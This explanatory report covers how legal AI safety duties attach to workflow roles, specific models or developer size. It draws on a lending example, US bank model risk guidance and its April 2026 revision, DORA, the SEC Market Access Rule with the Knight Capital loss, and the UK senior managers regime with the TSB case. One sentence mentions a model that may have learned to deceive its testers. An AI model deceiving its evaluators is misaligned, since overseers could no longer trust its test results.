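# Attaching AI safety obligations to workflow roles or to specific models

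## What a safety duty can be attached to

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty to prevent, detect or correct harm that an AI system may cause. Some of these duties come from new statutes about AI, and others from older laws on banking, aviation, consumer protection or discrimination, which apply to AI as they apply to any other tool. Lawmakers and regulators must decide what triggers each duty and who must carry it out. They have used three kinds of trigger: the job that an AI system does in a process, the properties of the model inside it, and the size or spending of the company that trained the model.

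Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its AI software misread the applicant's income. The lender might have prevented the refusal by testing the software more thoroughly, the firm that sold the software by building in a better check, and the company that trained the underlying model by making it read documents more reliably. Which of them had a duty to do so, and on what basis?

### A lender, a vendor and a developer

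The lender in this example buys its software from a vendor that has trained no AI of its own and pays a developer for access to a general-purpose model. The software uses that same model three times on every application. The model first extracts figures, such as income and existing debts, from payslips and bank statements. It then recommends approval or refusal, and finally checks the recommendation against the figures and the lender's written policy. If the model misreads a monthly salary of 5,200 as 2,500, the recommendation will rest on the wrong number. A resulting refusal may still pass the check because it agrees with the misread figure.

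Each of these jobs is a workflow role, meaning the job an AI system does at one step of a process. The model is the trained component, which the vendor could also use to draft marketing letters. An AI system, such as the vendor's lending product, is a model together with the software, instructions, tools and safeguards that make it usable for a task.

Several laws assign duties according to whether something is a model or a system, so the distinction needs care. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions of a model were scarcer and vaguer than definitions of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, the computation that applies those numbers to an input. Under this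 definition, the vendor's standing instructions and the database of lending policies that the software consults belong to the system rather than the model, so the vendor can change how loan applications turn out without changing the model. If the vendor trained a small set of extra parameters and attached them to the model, those would be part of the model. A filter on inputs or outputs can fall on either side, depending on whether it contains trained parameters.

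American bank supervisors use the word "model" to mean a quantitative method, so a scoring formula with no AI in it can count as a model. The term "AI system" is also imprecise. Sun and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading of the OECD's 2019 description, a program that produces a credit score is not an AI system by itself, because it has no part that acts on the world. In the OECD's diagram, people can be that part, in which case the system would include the bank employee who approves or denies the loan.

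The organisation that trains a model is its developer. The names for the other parties come mostly from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definitions. A provider places a model or an AI system on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The lender is therefore a deployer, and the vendor is the provider of an AI system. The developer is also a provider, because it places a general-purpose AI model on the market. This is the Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many systems. The system's intended purpose is the use the vendor specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

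One firm can hold several of these positions. A lender that trained its own model and built its own software would be developer, provider and deployer at once. Authors also use these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" to mean an organisation that adapts a trained model for a specific use, which in the lending example is the vendor.

### Trigger, duty-holder and safeguarded thing

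Arguments about AI regulation often conflate three things that a rule can specify separately. The trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that must carry out the duty and is accountable for failing to do so. The safeguarded thing is whatever the duty-holder must test, restrict or protect, such as a model, a database, a step in a process or the company's own security arrangements.

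In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending practices. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes among some groups of applicants. The office relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending law. Making loan decisions triggered Earnest's duties, and the allegations also covered arbitrary assessments by its human staff. The duties did not depend on how much computing power had gone into the models or on who had trained them.

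A criminal case from China is the clearest illustration of who can hold a safety duty. AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app built on another company's language model, routinely produced sexually explicit text. Its two makers argued that this ability was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held the pair responsible for text the model had generated because of what they had done at the system level, which included changing the model's instructions and configuring its safety constraints.

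In the American litigation against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, it was clear who had to comply, but the parties had to settle which component the restriction would cover. Clearview had collected billions of face images from the web and converted them into a searchable database. Its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from giving most private entities access to that database. The settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, which Clearview could still sell in the United States without the database.

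A legislator can combine these elements in ways that the usual labels hide. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a possible statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with a given amount of computation, and would regulate the developer's wider activities, such as its defences against sabotage by its own staff. A fact about a model would trigger this statute, but the statute would safeguard the company's internal security. Conversely, a rule triggered by a company's spending could require it to publish, for every model it offers, a document stating how that model should behave.

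The choice of trigger also doesn't settle who should hold the duty. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out three proposals: the developer is responsible, as in product liability; the institution that uses the system is responsible, whoever built it; or responsibility is divided among developers, operators and oversight staff according to their roles and capabilities. Giving the duty to any one party is difficult because knowledge is spread along the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers of the most capable general-purpose models tend to have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers are better placed to understand the particular use. In the lending example, the developer may know that its model performs poorly on certain scanned tables but not that a lender relies on it to read payslips,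 and the lender probably doesn't know about the weakness.

### Role, model or company as the trigger

A role-based rule applies because of the job that a system or person does, whichever model is involved. Much of the literature calls this "use-based" regulation. A rule on credit decisions, for example, would cover any lending software that recommends approval or refusal, regardless of the model it is built on. Some role-based rules single out AI, and others don't mention it. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball separates rules on particular uses of AI from laws on conduct, such as fraud, that apply regardless of technology. His example of the first is the AI Act's ban, with medical and safety exceptions, on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools. The same model can lawfully infer a user's mood at home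 and fall under the ban in a classroom. Drafters of role-based rules have to define where a role begins and ends. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to services such as banking, and Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition as including the subsidiary decisions made along the way. On that reading, even extracting income figures might count.

A model-based rule applies because of some property of the model, regardless of how anyone uses it. The usual property is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare a measured quantity with a fixed value and apply more scrutiny above it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act uses 10²⁵. In the lending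 example, the developer would owe the same duties if all its customers used the model to write children's stories. A rule could instead use capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Compute is easier to express as a number, although someone still has to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, and whether a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point should count twice.

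A company-based rule, also called an entity-based rule, applies because of a property of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this trigger for the largest AI developers, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Financial regulation already works partly in this way, since American banks with $250 billion or more in total assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. In the lending example, such a rule would cover the developer if it spent enough, and could extend to everything that company does. It would not cover the vendor, or the lender unless it also ran a very large AI research programme. A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among affiliates so that each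 stays below the threshold. Courts and regulators have seen this tactic before, and banking law has tests of common control to address it.

Some proposed thresholds don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The California report suggests counting a model's commercial users, which would measure how many businesses depend on it. That count would be a poor measure of what the model can do or what job it does for each business.

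### One model in many roles, many models in one role

Whether a safety duty attaches to a model or to a workflow role would matter less if each model did one job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, write that this used to be the norm. For example, a developer trained a credit-scoring system on past borrowers' data to predict one outcome, often working with the firm that would use it, and both knew what the system was for. A rule about the model and a rule about the role would have covered nearly the same system and the same two firms.

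The same general-purpose model may help decide on loans, screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write computer code, and its developer cannot foresee many of these uses. Wang and colleagues, who prefer rules about applications and their consequences, argue that the features common to all these uses tend to be technical ones, such as size and training compute, which correspond to no particular harm. But Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that some dangerous properties arise during training and that the eventual users have little ability to detect them. A lender, for example, can check whether its software misreads payslips but is poorly placed to find out whether the model has learned to deceive its testers.

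The triggers also divide the work inside the lending software differently. A rule on credit decisions plainly covers the recommendation. Its drafters would have to decide whether it covers extraction, and they might want it to require the checking step as a safeguard. A rule about the model treats all three steps the same. But a list of the roles alone would not show that one model performs all three, which matters for safety. If the model has trouble with a particular payslip layout, extraction and checking can fail on the same document, even if the checking step rereads the original. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

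The vendor can also switch to a cheaper model from another developer over a weekend, without changing the lender's screens or procedures. Under a role-based rule, the duties attached to credit decisions continue, although the vendor's tests of the old model are now weak evidence about the new one. Under a model-based rule, duties that applied to the old model may not apply to the replacement if its developer used less training compute than the threshold. Under a company-based rule, the duties depend on who trained the replacement, so a capable model from a small developer may carry none, while all of a very large developer's duties apply even if its model is modest.

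## Model risk guidance for American banks

Bank supervisors had worked out how lenders should check statistical predictions before general-purpose AI models existed, because banks had long used such predictions to decide who could borrow. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another federal supervisor, adopted it in 2017, and it remained the standard until the three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

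The guidance described what examiners expected to find when they inspected a bank, but it was not a statute. It made the bank responsible for every method it used, including those it had bought. A covering letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied the guidance to institutions of every size, allowing for their complexity and how heavily they relied on models.

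### Scope by method, scrutiny by use

The agencies defined a model as "a quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. A "bank model" in this sense could be as simple as a formula that awards points for income and repayment history. The inputs could be expert judgements, as long as the output was a quantity. An AI model that drafts marketing letters would have fallen outside the definition because it doesn't produce quantitative estimates, although the agencies asked banks in a footnote to also keep methods that were more qualitative under "a rigorous control process".

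The definition determined whether the guidance applied, but the amount of work required depended on what the bank did with the estimate. The agencies wanted the most rigorous checks where a model materially affected business decisions and where its failure would be particularly harmful to the bank's finances. A bank would therefore examine a formula for approving mortgages much more closely than one for predicting Friday's branch visits, even if the mathematics were identical. In the terms used for AI rules, a bank's use of a certain kind of method triggered the duty, and the workflow role determined how demanding that duty was.

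The agencies paid attention to how banks use models because they saw two main causes of "model risk", their term for the potential harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused output. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for a job or market it wasn't designed for. Testing the formula in isolation can catch only the first problem.

### Builders, owners and validators

The guidance divided the work among people with different interests. Developers built the bank model, tested it and documented its limits. An owner in the business unit that used it, such as the consumer lending department, was accountable for its use and performance. This role was internal to the bank and did not carry the personal legal duty that some financial regulators impose on named managers. Validators judged whether the bank model was fit for its purpose. They generally could not be its developers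 or users, and they could have no stake in the verdict. Control staff could restrict the model's use, and internal auditors checked whether the arrangement worked.

This division rested on a principle the agencies called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get things changed. They wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who reports to the head of lending may lack the incentive to object, and one whose reports nobody reads lacks the influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC didn't think complaints from users could replace effective challenge, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume will probably notice when a scorecard refuses good customers, but may not mention that it accepts bad ones.

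Validators assessed a bank model's design and the evidence behind it, monitored the model in operation, and compared its predictions with what later happened. Monitoring included counting how often staff overrode the model's result, because frequent overrides suggested that it needed revision. Banks had to review each model at least once a year. If validation found significant deficiencies, they were to stop using the model or limit its use very tightly until they had fixed them.

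Each bank also kept a firm-wide inventory of its bank models, with one party responsible for maintaining it. Each entry listed the bank model's purpose, actual use, any restrictions, the people responsible and the validation dates. The agencies also thought it useful to list underlying components, which could include other bank models. For the lending software described earlier, such a list could show that all three steps share one AI model. The agencies also told banks to look for anything that might affect several bank models at once, which would include a common-cause failure.

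### One score, two justifications

Together, several provisions of the guidance effectively required a separate justification for each use of a model, although no single sentence did. Validators had to test a model against its business uses. Banks had to verify through monitoring that any extension of a model beyond its original scope was valid. A bank that could not complete validation before putting an existing model to a new use needed compensating controls. Any variation that warranted its own validation had to be listed separately in the inventory.

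One approval wouldn't be enough, because a validator who approves a model for one use may learn little about whether it suits another. Suppose a scorecard sorts 3,000 loan applicants into three equal groups and predicts that 1%, 2% and 4% of them will default. The true rates are 2%, 4% and 8%. If the bank uses the score only to choose the two safer groups, it will choose correctly, because the scorecard ranks the groups in the right order. If it then uses the same score to set money aside for losses on those 2,000 loans, it will provide for 30 defaults when 60 will occur. The 2011 text drew this distinction in general terms, noting that the ability to separate good risks from bad matters when a bank ranks borrowers, and that accuracy matters when it forecasts a value.

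### Checking a product from the outside

Many banks buy their models from vendors, who often keep the code and data secret. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank still had to obtain evidence from the vendor about the product's design, intended use, test results and limitations, and then validate its own use of the product. If it couldn't inspect the code or data, it had to rely more on tests that didn't require access to them.

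Suppose the lender in the running example is a national bank, and its software returns a risk score with each recommendation. The bank could submit the same application with a monthly income of 5,200, then 5,100, then 5,000, and see whether the score changed sensibly, which is called sensitivity analysis. It could compare the scores with those of another product, which the agencies called benchmarking. Later it could check the scores against its own customers' repayments. The bank had to document and justify any changes it made to the settings. It also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product or went out of business.

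These tests can find many problems, but only in situations that somebody thought to try. They also fit a supply chain with one seller better than the chain behind modern AI software. The vendor in the example did not train the model it sells access to, so it may not be able to answer the bank's questions about training data. The developer could answer them but has no contract with the bank. A vendor might also switch to a cheaper model over a weekend. The guidance called for validation of material changes before they took effect, which would surely cover such a switch if the vendor told the bank about it.

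### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. The OCC announced the change in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve in letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, which appears among the Federal Reserve's rules as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps much of the old vocabulary, including effective challenge, validation, inventories and the outside checking of vendor products, but now mostly as descriptions of "sound practice".

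The guidance now defines a bank model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The agencies dropped mathematical theories from the definition and expressly excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software not based on such theories. They also loosened the organisational requirements by removing the annual review and by making the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the bank. How a model is used still matters a great deal, because a bank judges its materiality by its purpose and by how significant its output is to business decisions. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice is to consider further analysis.

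The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with unusually many or complex bank models may also find it relevant. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can no longer criticize a bank solely for skipping validation. The agencies reserved the power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice, the general legal standard for conduct that endangers a bank.

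The revised text also describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 version had included damage to a bank's reputation. Neither version focused mainly on the borrower. If the software refuses a loan because it misread a payslip, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the bank loses only the profit on one loan. Fair lending and consumer protection law addresses the harm to applicants. Model risk guidance could protect them indirectly, by making banks find errors they would otherwise have little financial reason to look for.

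A footnote excludes from the guidance both generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions. The agencies explain that these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. On the same day, the OCC rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which covered the role that lending software now performs.

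### The same job with a different tool

A bank with $100 billion in assets might use a statistical scorecard to estimate how likely each applicant is to default. Under the April guidance, the scorecard is a bank model, and an important one if the loan portfolio is large. If the bank replaces it with a general-purpose language model that reads the same information and returns the same kind of percentage, the applicants, the loans and the possible losses don't change. The 2011 definition would most naturally have covered the language model, because its output is still a quantitative estimate, but the April guidance doesn't cover it because it is generative. If the bank had chosen a different machine-learning technique, such as a large set of decision trees, the guidance would still apply.

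The guidance thus ties scrutiny to purpose but uses the type of technology to decide which tools it covers. The old guidance also defined its scope by technology, but so broadly that a bank could rarely move a job into or out of scope by changing tools. It was less clear about lending software that returned only "approve" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. That output might not have counted as a quantitative estimate, and the bank would have had only the footnote on qualitative methods for guidance.

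The exclusion also applies to only part of some processes. If the bank keeps its scorecard and uses a language model only to extract income from payslips, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the extraction. A careful validator would still want to know how often the extraction is wrong, because the April text treats input quality as part of a bank model's risk. In the vendor's product, a general-purpose model performs all three steps, so the guidance covers none of them.

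It is reasonable to test these tools differently, because the same input can produce different outputs and a developer may update a hosted model without any action by the bank, so a validation report can go out of date quickly. The April guidance already lets the nature and frequency of validation vary with the method and its use, so the agencies could have kept credit decisions in scope and let banks choose suitable checks for a language model. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complained that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI for themselves.

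Leaving language models out of the guidance matters less in practice than leaving them out of a binding rule would, since a bank that ignores the guidance for its scorecard faces no criticism either. But it leaves banks without a shared standard for language models. A validator who wants to delay a scorecard can cite a text that three federal agencies wrote for that purpose, while a colleague who wants to delay a language model has to rely on the bank's own policies.

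### What still applies to the excluded tools

The footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls over anything the guidance doesn't cover. Existing law still applies, and supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. How often they will do so is less certain. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices dated 27 August. An OCC release reposted as Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* said that the agency may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring a similar response at a community bank. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism.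 According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

Software that banks buy also comes under separate guidance on third parties, which the agencies issued in 2023 and now intend to replace. Under the September proposal, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal, like the current guidance, is non-binding. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

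By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term follows an executive order and covers what the agency previously called artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply that the software outperforms people.

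In this document the OCC (2026) returned to an approach based on workflow roles. Its examiners may rank a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much authority to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the agency says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The scorecard and the language model that replaced it would initially rank the same, because a wrong credit decision has the same consequences in either case. The language model might then need closer monitoring because its output varies more.

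The framework is particularly relevant to the tools that the April guidance left out, but it creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless tells clients that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. The steps it lists include documenting what a system may and may not do, before deployment and after any material change, and keeping an inventory that records where each system came from. Parts of the old model risk regime may therefore return through examiners' questions, at least in banks that the OCC supervises.

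State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that later that month state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI.

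The federal agencies did not present the exclusion as final. In April they promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's list of bulletins, which runs to 2 December, contains no such request. Since the OCC announced both the April guidance and the joint proposal on third parties in bulletins, the agencies had most likely not issued the request by then.

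### Many banks, one supplier

A bank that tests its lending software carefully still sees only its own results. Suppose 200 banks buy the same product, and its model misreads one payslip in every 2,000. If each bank tests a random sample of 500 payslips, about 78% of the banks will find no error. Most of the others will find exactly one, which is easy to dismiss as a bad scan. The combined 100,000 payslips would contain about 50 errors, probably enough to show that they all involve the same layout. But the guidance on model risk has each bank add up risks across its own models, and assigns nobody to add them up across banks.

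An outage, security breach or faulty update at a shared supplier can also affect all its customers at once. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (October 2026), Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain growing AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets American supervisors examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. In September 2026 they issued the third-party proposal announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), along with a statement about "core" providers, which run the basic account and payment systems of many small banks.

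The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and report them to the authorities. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure would have a systemic effect. They consider how many important institutions depend on a supplier, whether those institutions use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. This trigger, based on dependence, resembles the California report's idea of counting a model's commercial users, but under DORA the authorities also consider who the users are and what they need the service for.

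One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations on matters such as security and continuity of service. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The supplier can decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service. The firms remain responsible for their own compliance.

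The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. It did not include any company that mainly develops general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Several listed companies belong to groups that train such models, though, and many banks use other developers' models through these cloud services. A lead overseer might therefore examine the platform that hosts a model without having direct authority over the separate company that trained it.

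Designating a developer would solve only part of the problem, because DORA mainly covers whether technology is secure, available and well managed. A model that runs without interruption but misreads one payslip in 2,000 could meet most of those requirements. An overseer might find the error while examining the quality of the service, but DORA isn't designed to test credit decisions.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system, and the financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to the sector. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported that the government had not yet designated any suppliers. It urged ministers to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the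 year.

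## Trading controls and named managers in finance

Under model risk guidance, a bank examines a method before relying on it. Financial regulators also use two kinds of rule that work even when nobody fully understands the software. Both apply to AI without mentioning it. American brokers must block dangerous orders just before they reach an exchange, whatever program produced them. British financial firms must name a senior person responsible for each part of the business, including the parts that run on a supplier's technology.

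### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

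The program was a router that split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a scheme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg to switch on the new code.

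Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg without it. In late July 2012, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

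When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting reactivated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

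Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 automated emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one internal account and couldn't tell where it was coming from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which reactivated Power Peg on those as well.

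That internal account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the final position of about $6.65 billion had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million within the first second.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC penalised Knight for its missing controls rather than for the software fault. Those controls were mandatory under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explained that some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth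 $720 million.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) covers any broker or dealer with access to an exchange or similar trading system, including one that lets customers use its access. The broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but it can't assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

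Knight had controls in its other systems but lacked adequate ones in the router, the last point before orders reached the exchange. Knight capped the price of orders relative to the best price in the market, but the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. In March 2012 the chief executive had certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this wording was an unintended drafting error but still treated it as a violation, because a firm can have processes without having controls that comply.

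Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013) press release. The penalty was under 3% of what Knight had already lost, and the risk of such losses already gives brokers a financial reason to be careful. One reason to impose a legal duty as well is to protect others trading in the same stocks. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

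### The same limit for any algorithm

Access to the market triggers this duty, and the broker holds it whatever kind of program chose the order. If a broker replaced its router with an AI agent, or a hedge fund let a language model pick its trades, the broker would still have to stop orders above the limit. The check needs only the price and size of the order and a running total of the firm's exposure. The bank guidance of April 2026, by contrast, stops covering a job when a language model replaces the scorecard that did it.

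A limit of this kind also works before anyone has found the fault. Knight's technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept sending orders. With a working limit, they could have looked for it after the router had stopped.

A broker that adopts a new trading model would still need to test the installation and consider whether its existing limits suit the way the new model trades. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no adequate procedures for installing new code or keeping old code from running, and found that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

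A broker must also set its own limits on how much it is prepared to lose, even if it buys its control software from a vendor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for American brokers, and some proposals for AI oversight are patterned on it. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA criticises firms that let an exchange or trading platform set their financial thresholds without their involvement. It also asks firms that use vendors' control software how they keep direct and exclusive control of the thresholds.

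### Named managers in Britain

The chief executive certifies one set of controls, but Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime applies personal responsibility much more widely. It began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, enforces it alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

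A firm needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior management post. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will answer for. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose jobs could do significant harm, and the firm itself certifies each year that they are fit for the work.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. A regulator can enforce this in two ways. Under the statute, it must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. It can also use a conduct rule that applies the reasonable-steps standard directly to the manager. Either way, the regulator must prove its case,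 and a bad outcome alone is not enough.

### TSB and its supplier's letter

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. SABIS, a technology company in the same corporate group, had built the platform and was running it with help from its own subcontractors.

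Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) describes the case as the first of its kind. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how the regulator used the conduct rule to build its case.

Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of TSB's technology and the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS under the PRA's outsourcing rules, and the PRA had already found that TSB managed that relationship badly. Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023) reports that the two regulators had fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

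The PRA found that Abarca did not make sure the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope, although he knew that some services had moved to the new platform early and run into trouble. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident of being ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on subcontractors' assurances, most of which came with caveats. The PRA considered these documents to be partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the assurances critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter before the final decision on 18 April. He told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation, and the board papers did not include the letter.

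The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It didn't have to show that he had caused the technical faults, which mostly concerned configuration, capacity and coding. It made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early.

The notice states that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". Abarca's duty came from his post, so it would have been the same if TSB had chosen another supplier or platform.

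### Applying the rules to AI

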